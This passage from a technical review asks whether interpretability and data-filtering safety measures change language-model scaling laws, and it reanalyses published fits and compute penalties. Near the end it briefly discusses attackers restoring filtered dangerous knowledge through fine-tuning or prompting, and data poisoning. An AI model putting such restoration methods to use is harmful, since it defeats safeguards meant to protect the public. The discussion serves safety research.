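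Extrapolation is much less reliable. The team estimated that all the changes they considered together saved a factor of 3,360 at 2023 levels of compute. Widening or narrowing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, while holding the curves in place at 10^16 FLOPs, gave estimates from 485 to 35,860. Holding the factor A fixed instead, which pins the curves at one FLOP, gave estimates from 17 to 2.16 million.

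Tuning is the other weakness. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so Gundlach and colleagues accept that better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponent.

### Optimizers that lose their advantage

Research on newer optimizers shows how much tuning can matter. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo transform each parameter matrix as a whole, while AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Papers introducing new optimizers have often reported that these optimizers reach a given loss twice as fast as AdamW.

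In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care. Correcting only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, which means that many of the gains reported for other optimizers reflected a weak baseline. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion parameters. From a curve fitted to 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

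Muon's advantage over AdamW falls from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grow from 0.13 to 1.2 billion parameters, which looks like a better offset with a worse exponent. With data scaled in proportion, that growth takes about 85 times as much compute. If AdamW's raw-loss exponent is 0.050, this fall implies that Muon's exponent is lower by a little under 0.003. The four-budget experiment considered earlier had a half-width of 0.0095, more than three times that difference.

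Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, instead attribute the optimizers' loss of advantage in larger models to poorly chosen settings. They derived rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as a model gets wider and deeper. With those rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the rules were incorrect.

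It is hard to say who is right, because a slight mismatch in Muon's settings could have gone unnoticed. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their settings to the largest size but checked them there with a full search only for AdamW, where the two agreed to within 0.003 nats. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) likewise tuned at 124 and 210 million parameters and carried most settings up to 720 million, and it too found that the advantage of matrix-based optimizers shrank with size. This doubt is greater for a safety measure, which will usually have been tuned far less than Muon.

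Theoretical work has not settled whether changing the optimizer changes the exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that it did in a simplified regression problem, but left open whether this holds for large language models. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) compares seven optimizers whose losses fell differently during training. After tuning, loss fell with the amount of data at the same exponent, one third, for all seven.

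Some published fits can't show whether a change to training moves the exponent, because they use the same exponent for every case. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) gives every optimizer the same exponents and floor and lets each differ only in how efficiently it uses parameters and data. The equal exponents are an assumption, like the shared slopes that Cai and colleagues gave to all model families.

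### Gaps between kinds of text

A single model can also improve at different rates on different material. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, divide the loss on one kind of text by the loss on a baseline and fit

G(C) = γ·C^Δ,

where γ sets the initial gap and Δ is the baseline's exponent minus the other text's. A negative Δ means that the gap closes as compute grows. They trained 255 models between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, 85 on each of three text collections, and interpreted Δ only when its sign was statistically significant.

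On MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, the gaps between subjects mostly closed. For models trained on openly licensed text, the humanities trailed science and mathematics by 29% at the smallest budget and by no more than 5% at the largest. Among varieties of English, by contrast, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5% on American English with each tenfold increase in compute, while Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3 to 0.8%. Varieties with more English speakers online tended to improve faster (correlation about 0.83). Increasing the training data for a model of fixed size left the gaps almost unchanged, so the shifts came from increasing model size.

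These fits use raw loss, and different kinds of text surely have different floors. In the running example, a variety of English with the same exponent but a floor 0.1 nats higher would fall behind by about 0.6% per tenfold increase in compute, which is within the range for Nigerian English. The correlation with the number of speakers suggests that the floor is not the whole explanation.

A safety measure can therefore change the exponent for one subject without changing the average exponent. This seems most likely when the measure changes how much of that subject the model sees in training.

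### How far the precedents apply to a safety measure

Of the changes reviewed here, only the move from the LSTM to the transformer clearly changed the exponent. Most of the experiments could have detected only a large change, so the results support the claim that large changes in exponent are uncommon, but not the stronger presumption that a new safety measure will move only the offset.

This evidence is also biased by selection. Developers kept these changes because they helped, and they tend to drop an architecture that does well in small models but disappoints in large ones, often before anyone fits a careful curve to it. Published comparisons therefore probably include too few changes that worsen the exponent. Safety measures aren't filtered this way, because developers adopt them to make models safer and may keep one even if it hurts performance more at larger scales.

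Reading the comparisons backwards, from the newer method to the older one, avoids part of this problem. Replacing a transformer with an LSTM forces everything the model remembers through a fixed-size memory, and the disadvantage from that restriction grew with scale. Going back to older transformer components caused a small disadvantage that grew slowly, if at all. A safety measure that restricts how information passes through a model may resemble the LSTM more than the older transformer, though both analogies are loose.

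Measures that change the training text have even less precedent. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives the exponent from the structure of the data, treating a dataset as many separate subtasks of very unequal size. If a network learns each subtask easily, the exponent depends only on how the sizes are distributed, so replacing one capable architecture with another doesn't change it. If the network struggles with each subtask, the exponent also depends on the network's ability to fit complicated functions. That would fit both the 2017 finding and the LSTM's poor results, but Brill tested the theory only on toy datasets. Hestness and colleagues also suggested that beating the power law might require changes to the data, such as filtering. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. The architecture and optimizer results are therefore poor evidence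 about a measure that removes documents.

A small experiment adds little evidence, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much weight the precedents get. Suppose a developer starts out 80% confident that a measure leaves the exponent at 0.050, and gives a 20% chance that it falls to 0.045. The four-budget experiment would detect that fall about one time in five, and would raise a false alarm one time in twenty. If it finds no difference, the developer's confidence should rise only from 80% to 83%. Someone who doubts that the precedents apply to safety measures, and so starts at 50%, should end at 54%.

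## Controlled experiments: interpretability built into training

A scaling sweep by Guide Labs tests a safety measure directly, unlike the comparisons of optimizers and architectures. The company trained language models with and without a component that makes their predictions easier to trace. Madsen and colleagues report the full results, and the company's web summary describes the penalty for interpretability as "a fixed offset, not a growing tax". The company has an interest in that conclusion because it builds such models, but it published enough numbers for outsiders to check it.

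### The concept module

An ordinary language model computes a hidden state for each position in the text, a list of numbers from which an output layer scores every possible token. Guide Labs' concept module sits between the two and rewrites the hidden state h as a sum,

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. An automated pipeline labelled the training text with these concepts before training. The second part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is what the two sums don't capture. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score splits exactly into one contribution per concept and one from the residual.

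Training adds three terms to the usual loss. They reward the model for detecting the labelled concepts, push the discovered concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, and penalise overlap between the two groups. Training also drops the residual at random so that the model doesn't rely on it too much. In Steerling-8B, the company's 8-billion-parameter model, concepts account for about 88% of the output scores by magnitude.

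How much the concept module hurts performance depends heavily on whether it has a residual. Ismail and colleagues described an earlier module without one, so every prediction had to pass entirely through concepts. When Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the residual raised the loss throughout training and cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, from about 36% to 31%. They kept the residual, citing "the uncertainty over how that cost would compound at larger scale". Their scaling results therefore apply to the design with a residual. The only scaling evidence for the design without one is the earlier post's parallel lines, which are based on three model sizes per family.

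### Four families and four budgets

The 2026 sweep covers two kinds of model, autoregressive (generating one token after another) and diffusion (filling in masked tokens), each with and without the module. Guide Labs ran an IsoFLOP sweep for each of these four families, with four to six model sizes at each compute budget.

| Families | Compute budgets (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| Without the module | 6 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19, 10^20 |
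| With the module | 10^19, 3 × 10^19, 1.1 × 10^20, 3.09 × 10^20 |

Much of this design is careful. All the runs used the same text and optimizer, the compute totals include the module's own arithmetic, and the team ran a final learning-rate decay for each checkpoint instead of estimating its effect.

The two series share only two budgets, which weakens the comparison. Guide Labs moved the interpretable models to higher budgets because the module is larger than the rest of the network in the smallest models, which made the lowest budget unreliable. But because of the loss floor, moving to the higher budgets lowers the fitted raw-loss exponent by about 0.006 in the running example, even if the module has no effect. Held and colleagues avoided this problem by using matched budgets.

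Guide Labs also accepted runs within 15% of each target budget. At an exponent of 0.060, a 15% error in compute changes the loss by about 0.8%. Every model had the same peak learning rate, 4 × 10^−4, whatever its size or family, which may have changed the slopes of the four lines by different amounts.

### The fitted exponents

If the cost were a fixed offset, each pair of families would have the same exponent. The fitted values differ.

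| Family | Exponent (raw loss) | Floor in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with module | 0.070 | 1.193 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with module | 0.072 | 1.942 (1.00 to 2.10) |

Madsen and colleagues report the exponents with a minus sign. They estimated the exponents by fitting straight lines to the best loss at each budget, and the floors separately by fitting a surface to all the runs in a family.

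The interpretable models improve faster in both pairs, but Guide Labs attributes their steeper slopes to a bias in the smallest models. Taken at face value, the slopes imply that the compute penalty would shrink with each tenfold increase in compute, by about 28% for the autoregressive models and 46% for the diffusion models. If both penalties were twofold at 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, the diffusion lines would cross at about 4 × 10^20 FLOPs and the autoregressive lines at about 4 × 10^21. Beyond those budgets, adding the module would reduce the compute needed, though Guide Labs doesn't claim this.

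The difference may also be mostly noise. Madsen and colleagues give 90% intervals of about ±0.002 for the exponents of both interpretable families, which would clearly separate them from the plain models. But they report an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) of 0.976 for the interpretable diffusion models. For a line through four points with a slope of 0.072, that R² implies a scatter of about 2% around the line and a standard error of 0.008 on the slope. This gives a 90% interval of ±0.023, more than ten times as wide as the published one. The bootstrap behind the published intervals may have included the uncertainty within each budget but not the scatter between budgets.

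The corresponding 95% interval for the interpretable diffusion exponent runs from 0.038 to 0.106. Even if the plain models' exponent of 0.053 were exact, the data would be compatible with a penalty that, with each tenfold increase in compute, grows 2.5-fold, stays constant or falls by two thirds. Madsen and colleagues give no R² for the autoregressive lines. If those points scatter as much as the diffusion points, the smaller difference in exponents, 0.010, is not significant either.

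The exponents for model size also look noisy. With the module, the best model size grew faster with compute in the autoregressive family (the exponent rose from 0.528 to 0.621) but more slowly in the diffusion family (it fell from 0.632 to 0.503). It is hard to see why the same module would have opposite effects. An appendix on the final learning-rate decay also gives two values for the interpretable diffusion family's exponent, 0.686 in the text and 0.503 in the table.

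### A fixed library in a growing model

Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the concept library's fixed size. A small network has to carry the same 33,732 known concepts as a large one, so its loss is unusually high. This burden shrinks as the network grows, so the loss curve falls faster than it otherwise would.

The burden certainly shrinks. The last column below applies their formula for compute per token to their published model dimensions.

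| Network size without the module | Module's share of all parameters | Extra compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 191% |
| 85 million | 55% | 52% |
| 200 million | 38% | 31% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 4% | 3% |

But the 89% applies to a model far too small to be the best choice at these budgets. Suppose the best network grows from 200 million parameters at the lowest budget for the interpretable models to 1.5 billion at the highest. The extra arithmetic then falls from 31% to 10%, which raises the fitted raw-loss exponent in the running example by about 0.004. This is less than the observed differences of 0.010 and 0.019, and the mismatched budgets should have lowered the exponent by slightly more than 0.004.

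The library may worsen small models' predictions as well as add computation. A network with only a few hundred numbers in its hidden state may have trouble representing tens of thousands of concepts while also predicting text. Guide Labs could test its explanation by training some small models with libraries reduced in proportion to the network. If the explanation is right, the exponent for these models should move back towards that of the plain models.

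The fall in overhead as models grow also depends on the concept library staying fixed, but Guide Labs wants vocabularies of millions of concepts. By its formula, a million known concepts and three million discovered ones would roughly double the compute per token of an 8-billion-parameter model. If a developer's library grows with its models, the overhead may never fall to the few per cent in the last row.

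### Can the lower floor be real?

In both pairs, the fitted floor is about 0.7 nats lower for the interpretable model. If this difference were real, an interpretable model with unlimited compute would, on average, give the actual next token about twice the probability that the best plain model could.

The architecture gives no reason to expect this. When the residual is kept, the three parts add up to the original hidden state, so the output layer receives what it would have received without the module. A plain transformer could therefore compute the same predictions. The concept labels might still help a model learn, since they contain information about the text that ordinary training doesn't provide, but they would more plausibly speed up learning than lower the limit by 0.7 nats.

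Steerling-8B provides another check. It reached a loss of 2.72 nats, only 0.06 above the fitted floor for plain diffusion models. If that fit were exactly right, removing the module could never have improved Steerling-8B's loss by more than 0.06 nats, however much compute Guide Labs used. The fitted floor is probably too high for the plain models, too low for the interpretable models, or both.

The shrinking overhead doesn't explain the lower floors either. In the running example, an overhead that falls from 31% to 10% makes the curve flatten sooner, so a fit with a floor overestimates that floor by 0.06 nats. The comparison is loose because Madsen and colleagues fitted a surface in model size and training tokens instead of this simple curve. Still, the trade-off between floor and exponent seen in the Chinchilla data is a more likely cause of the lower floors than any effect of the module.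 The intervals in the table are already wide, and those of the diffusion pair overlap.

### The test at 8 billion parameters

Guide Labs also used the small interpretable diffusion models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which it trained with 7.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweep.

| Method | Predicted loss | Error (actual loss 2.72) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface with a floor | 2.61 | 0.11 |
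| Straight line in log loss | 2.25 | 0.47 |

Guide Labs presents the first result as evidence that developers can plan interpretable models as they plan ordinary ones. But an error of 0.11 nats corresponds to a large difference in compute. The straight-line prediction and its slope imply a fitted loss of about 3.34 nats at the top of the sweep. A curve that falls from there to 2.61, with a floor of 1.94, reaches 2.72 with about a third of the compute the company used, and the straight line reaches it with about a fourteenth.

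Part of the error may come from differences in how the models were trained. The sweep used only real web text and sampled the amount of masking uniformly. The large model also trained on synthetic text, mathematics and code, and for most of the run it used a schedule that gradually increased the masking. Anyone extrapolating from small experiments to a product will face similar differences.

The straight line's failure shows that the exponent of 0.072 didn't last. Between the top of the sweep and Steerling-8B, loss fell with an average exponent of about 0.038. Loss would also have fallen more slowly for plain models over that range, but we can't tell by how much, because Guide Labs did not report a matched 8-billion-parameter model without the module. The test therefore measures how well the losses of small interpretable models predict that of a large one, but not how much interpretability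 raised loss at that size.

Instead, Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with models from other organisations, as does Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026). In Madsen and colleagues' comparison, it averages 51.6% over seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), which they estimate used about twice as much compute. The lead comes from the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, Steerling-8B averages 61.8%, against 64.0% for LLaMA2 and 64.3% for DeepSeek. A final stage of training on a mixture with more mathematics and code had raised its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 14% to 44%. Differences in training data can easily hide a moderate loss of performance from interpretability, or make one appear where there is none.

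### Scoring the same models in different ways

For diffusion models, the exponent also depends on how researchers calculate the loss. An autoregressive model has one natural loss, but a diffusion model's loss depends on how much of the text is masked, since the task is much harder at 90% than at 10%. Researchers usually average over many masking rates to get an upper bound on the text's negative log-likelihood, and they can do this averaging in several ways.

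Madsen and colleagues scored their plain diffusion models in four ways.

| Method of scoring | Exponent | Fitted floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tokens masked | 0.071 | 1.93 |
| Average over nine fixed masking rates | 0.054 | 2.42 |
| Random masking rate for each batch (used in the main results) | 0.053 | 2.66 |
| Random masking rate for each block of 64 tokens | 0.039 | 3.35 |

The exponent changes by 0.032 between the first method and the last, more than the 0.019 difference Guide Labs measured between plain and interpretable diffusion models. With half the tokens masked, the plain models have almost the same exponent as the interpretable models do in the main results.

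When the team fixed the masking rate, the exponent fell steadily as the rate increased, from 0.120 with 10% of tokens masked to 0.013 with 90% masked. With most of the text hidden, even a very good model has little text to predict from, so extra compute barely helps. A 1% gap in loss would imply a compute penalty of 1.09× at an exponent of 0.120 and 2.15× at 0.013.

Madsen and colleagues describe the exponents as robust to the choice of method. That is fair for the exponent of the best model size, which stayed between 0.60 and 0.63 across the four methods, but not for the loss exponent. They are right that a comparison within a pair is valid when both families use the same method, but its result can still depend on which method that is, because the module may affect lightly masked text more than heavily masked text. They published the alternative scores for the plain models only. Scoring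 the interpretable sweep in the same four ways would show whether the difference in exponents holds across methods, without new training runs.

### A benchmark that fell while loss held steady

During Steerling-8B's main training run, validation loss fell quickly and then levelled off. Accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by roughly a quarter. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, also declined.

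The team blamed the masking schedule, which raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80% over the run. MMLU began to fall around when the schedule passed 50%. A later experiment supports this explanation. Two runs started from the final checkpoint and trained on the same 10 billion tokens with different masking. Uniform masking raised MMLU from 29.8% to 41.6%, while heavy masking lowered it to 28.0%.

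Guide Labs had first tested the schedule at about a billion parameters, where it gave very slightly lower validation loss than uniform masking. The company judged this small experiment mainly by loss, and so chose a setting that damaged the large model's knowledge. The schedule isn't part of the concept module, and the final stage of training repaired most of the damage. But the company chose diffusion partly because a masked token is a natural baseline for tracing which inputs mattered, so problems with training diffusion models are among the drawbacks of this route to interpretability.

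### The size of the penalty

Guide Labs tabulates exponents and floors but not the factor A or the best loss at each budget, so readers can't calculate a compute penalty from its tables. The loss axis in its plots runs from about 3 to 5 nats, so a gap that looks small could still mean a large penalty. For example, at a loss of 3 nats and an exponent of 0.060, a gap of 0.1 nats means the interpretable model needs 1.7 times as much compute. Readers could calculate the penalty if Guide Labs published the sixteen best losses, four for each family.

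Even that number would leave out the work of labeling more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts, which a separate model did and the training totals don't include. It would also leave out any loss from choosing diffusion over the more familiar autoregressive design, which the within-pair comparisons don't measure.

The benefit may change with scale too. All four of the company's measures of interpretability improved as training compute grew. A follow-up, Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), separated the effects of model size and training data. Larger models detected concepts better and kept known and discovered ones more distinct, while more data brought the concepts closer to their human labels. The split of compute between model size and data that minimises loss may therefore not be best for interpretability, and a developer who chooses a different split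 gets a higher loss for the same compute, which the sweep doesn't measure.

How much safety the module provides is also disputed. A LessWrong post about *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. The exact split of the output scores is a partial rebuttal, since changing a concept's contribution does change the prediction. But the split covers only the model's last step, and doesn't show how the earlier layers determine which concepts are activated.

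The sweep makes a very fast-growing penalty unlikely, at least for this module with a fixed library. A diffusion penalty that rose tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute would require an exponent of about 0.027, well below the interval calculated above. The sweep doesn't establish that the penalty is constant. Matched budgets, a few repeated seeds and one plain model at 8 billion parameters would test that claim much better than extrapolating only the interpretable series further.

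### Weight-sparse transformers

A more drastic way to build in interpretability has a far larger stated overhead. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network's computation easier to follow.

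To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance above a set level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model with the same pretraining loss. The complete circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for a person to check each one.

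Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, for both training and use. The delay formula converts this into a delay of about three to four years if effective compute grows 5-fold a year, or 16 to 24 months if it grows 30-fold. After that delay, the sparse model would still need more compute to run. The team concludes that these models "are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

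This estimate isn't based on a pair of fitted scaling curves, so it is unclear whether the penalty would grow, shrink or stay the same in larger models. Part of the penalty arises because hardware and software designed for dense matrices use most of their computation to multiply by zero. Better software and fixing the many neurons that stop responding during training could both reduce the penalty, but the team doesn't expect networks with scattered nonzero weights ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

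Making the models wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability, but the larger matrices require more arithmetic on ordinary hardware. Training on more text improved the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains an unsolved problem.

The two projects differ greatly in overhead, partly because they try to make different amounts of the model interpretable. Guide Labs' module labels the hidden state just before the output, while Gao and colleagues try to expose the computation inside the network. They also tried leaving an existing dense model unchanged and training a sparse one to imitate its internal steps. Learned mappings translate between the two models at each layer. In early tests, changing a feature in the sparse model and translating the change back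 altered the dense model's output as they expected. A developer who used this method would keep the dense model's full capability but would have to train the sparse model too, and comparing the dense model's scaling curves would not show that extra compute.

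## Controlled experiments: keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is meant to raise its loss in the forget domain, the subject it is not supposed to learn. A lower scaling exponent there is better than a worse offset, because the model then falls further behind a model trained without the measure as both grow. In the retain domains, any shift in the scaling curve is a safety cost, as it is when a developer builds interpretability into a model.

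### Removing medicine from the training text

Rathi and Radford (2026) measured both kinds of curve in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because the models they could train were too small to show real dangerous ability. The retain domains included biology, the subject that filtering was most likely to damage by accident.

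They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web text. At each size, one model learned from everything, and three others learned from text filtered in different ways:

- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels as medical.
- Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens but does not train it to predict them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never reads it.

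Filtering whole documents discards harmless text and still lets medical passages through. The classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in them were medical, and only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. In models of 521 million parameters, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering did for the same loss on medicine.

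### How a loss becomes a slowdown

Rathi and Radford convert the loss on medical text into compute in three steps.

1. Train a filtered model with compute C_f and measure its loss on medical articles.
2. Find the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss, by drawing straight lines between the unfiltered models' results on log-log axes.
3. Divide to get the slowdown, S = C_f/C_b.

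For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both grew with model size.

The larger figure, a slowdown of 7,000, goes beyond the range of the experiment. A compute-optimal model's training compute grows roughly as the square of its size, so the six model sizes span a factor of (1,816/61)², or about 890, in compute. A slowdown of 7,000 means the matching unfiltered model would use an eighth of the compute of the smallest one, which implies about 22 million parameters. Rathi and Radford must have extended the line to get there, unless the baseline includes a 13-million-parameter model that appears in their list of training settings. They don't say whether it does. The slowdown would be about 5,000 if the curve below 61 million parameters were 20% steeper than assumed, and about 12,000 if it were 20% shallower.

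The main finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation. If the matching unfiltered model would be smaller than the smallest one trained, then the largest filtered model predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model a thirtieth of its size, and the slowdown is at least 890-fold. The 30-fold slowdown for document filtering is well inside the range covered by the unfiltered models.

Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering lowers the exponent in the forget domain. If α is the unfiltered exponent and α′ the filtered one, both for raw loss, the slowdown grows as C^(1 − α′/α). As long as medical loss keeps falling with scale, α′ is above zero and the slowdown grows more slowly than compute. Compute grew 890-fold across the sweep, so the slowdown grew by less than that and must have been about 8 or more at the smallest size. Token removal seems to worsen both the offset and the exponent.

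The slowdown is not quite the compute penalty k defined earlier. S compares the filtered run with a smaller unfiltered run that does equally well, whereas k is the extra compute the filtered model would need to catch up with an unfiltered run of the same size. For two power laws,

k = S^(α/α′).

The two are equal if the exponents are. If filtering halved the exponent, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a penalty of 49 million.

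In the forget domain, the delay formula measures a benefit. If the slowdown stayed constant and effective compute grew 5-fold a year, document filtering would delay medical ability by 2.1 years and token removal would delay it by 5.5 years. At 30-fold growth, the delays would be 1 year and 2.6 years. A falling exponent would lengthen these delays, but with any exponent above zero, the model keeps learning the subject as it grows.

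### What the retain domains lose

Rathi and Radford describe the retain cost mostly in words. In multiple-choice tests of the 1.8-billion-parameter models, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Small models often score near chance on such tests, which could hide a moderate loss of ability. In a comparison with one random seed, answers to everyday instructions got very slightly worse.

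Loss would be a better guide to the trend. The team plotted loss on biology and on general non-medical text for every model, but reported no slowdown or exponent for either. By the slope formula, six sizes over this range with 0.5% scatter would give the difference between two raw-loss exponents to within about 0.003, three times as precise as the earlier four-budget example. Fitting the biology losses would be a good test of whether the slowdown from this safety measure grows with scale, although the team used the same ratio of text to model size throughout instead of finding the best ratio for each series.

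How much performance drops also depends on how strict the filter is. When Rathi and Radford filtered out a larger share of tokens, larger models came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, but performance fell in every domain.

### Selective gradient masking

Filtering fails when the classifier misses dangerous text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead keep the text and use selective gradient masking to confine what the model learns from it to parameters they can delete.

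1. Reserve a small part of each layer for the forget domain. In the main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as forget material, update only the reserved part.
3. On some of the text labelled as harmless, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
4. Train normally on everything else, including any forget material the classifier missed.
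5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, even unlabelled forget material mostly updates that part.

The team trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and used biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, as the forget domain. They compared masking with a weak filter that removed the biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. To convert losses into compute, they fitted a raw-loss power law to four models trained on unfiltered data, ranging from 34 to 254 million parameters.

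Shilov and colleagues use "compute penalty" to mean the percentage of compute that a method wastes. A penalty of p, written as a fraction, corresponds to a slowdown of 1/(1 − p) in Rathi and Radford's terms. The table gives the slowdown first and the published percentage in brackets.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (forget) | 20 (95%) | 25 (96%) | 100 (99%) |
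| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 1.08 (7%) | 3.0 (67%) | 1.6 (38%) |
| General knowledge | 0.91 (−10%) | 0.87 (−15%) | 1.06 (6%) |

The 100 is very approximate, because a percentage that rounds to 99% could mean anything from 67 to 200. In the same units, document filtering gives similar results in both papers, with 20 to 25 for biology at 254 million parameters and about 30 for medicine at 1.8 billion. The 100 for masking and the 7,000 for token removal don't show which method is better, because the subjects and model sizes differ and slowdowns from filtering grow with size.

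The 6% penalty on general knowledge (5% in an appendix) is too small to measure reliably here. Shilov and colleagues averaged three runs per method. With 0.5% scatter in loss and an exponent of 0.050, the standard error of such a comparison is about 8% of compute. The weak filter's 10% gain also suggests errors of several points. The team kept total training fixed, so other articles replaced the biology ones, but this gave the model only about 4% more general text. The rest of the gain must come from freed capacity or noise. The 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects is much clearer, and probably matters more to a developer whose users work in medicine or chemistry.

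One training run can also yield two models, a full version for trusted users and a safe version with the reserved part deleted. With the table's settings, however, the full version learned biology poorly, with a slowdown of 6.7. Looser settings reduced that to 1.4, but they also reduced the safe version's slowdown in biology to about 8.

### Why one size is not enough

Shilov and colleagues fitted the unfiltered curve to four model sizes, but they measured how much masking hurt retain performance at only one. At a single size, a change in the exponent can look the same as a change in the offset.

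Suppose the unfiltered exponent is 0.050 and the slowdown at 254 million parameters is exactly 1.06. If masking doesn't change the exponent, the compute penalty is still 1.06 after a millionfold increase in compute. If the masked exponent is 0.045, the penalty grows to about 5, and if it is 0.055, the penalty falls to about 0.3. All three cases fit the experiment. More runs at the same size would make the slowdown estimate more precise but would not show which case is right.

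The team did measure one trend, in what it calls leakage, using models of 8 to 64 million parameters. It trained them on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. It then measured the masked model's loss on Spanish and worked out how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In one case, a masked model trained with 144 million unlabelled tokens had the loss an ordinary model would reach with 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

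Leakage fell as models grew, which is encouraging for the forget domain but provides no evidence about the retain cost. Because leakage is a rate, and the largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, leakage would have to fall eightfold to keep the equivalent amount of Spanish constant. The reserved part stayed the same size, like Guide Labs' fixed concept library, so it became a smaller share of the network as models grew. If larger models need a larger reserved part, the trend in small models may not last.

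### Missed text and relearning

The two groups disagree somewhat about whether filtering will keep working at larger scales. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective as models grew. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A filter with a fixed error rate lets through more dangerous text when the corpus is larger, so in their view larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers.

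Rathi and Radford's results up to 1.8 billion parameters count against a strong version of this worry, at least for medicine. But they accept that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, which would reverse the trend. When they deliberately corrupted the labels of an accurate classifier, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

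A large slowdown also doesn't mean that the knowledge is hard to restore. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their masked model on biology text, and it caught up with the unfiltered model after 92 million tokens. An attacker with the model's weights would therefore need roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had read, which was only about 137 million tokens. Filtered models took 85 to 92 million tokens to catch up, and a model treated with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training, took 13 million.

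Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a proportion of their pretraining compute. Protection therefore weakened with scale, though more slowly for filtering than for RMU. A developer who releases model weights has to consider this weakening as well as the slowdown in the forget domain, which rises with scale.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) applied document filtering to a larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters. According to Rathi and Radford's summary, the filtered model resisted adversarial fine-tuning ten times better than the best post-training safeguards, but filtering gave little protection when an attacker supplied the missing information in the prompt. The result is evidence that filtering works beyond 1.8 billion parameters, but an experiment at one model size can't show how the retain cost changes with scale.

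### When training text is scarce

Filtering does little harm to a model when harmless text can replace what the filter removes, as in the Wikipedia experiment, but without a replacement the model has less to learn from. According to Shilov and colleagues, one classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and it removed more than 8% of the training data. More than half of the removed text was therefore harmless and could in principle have been kept.

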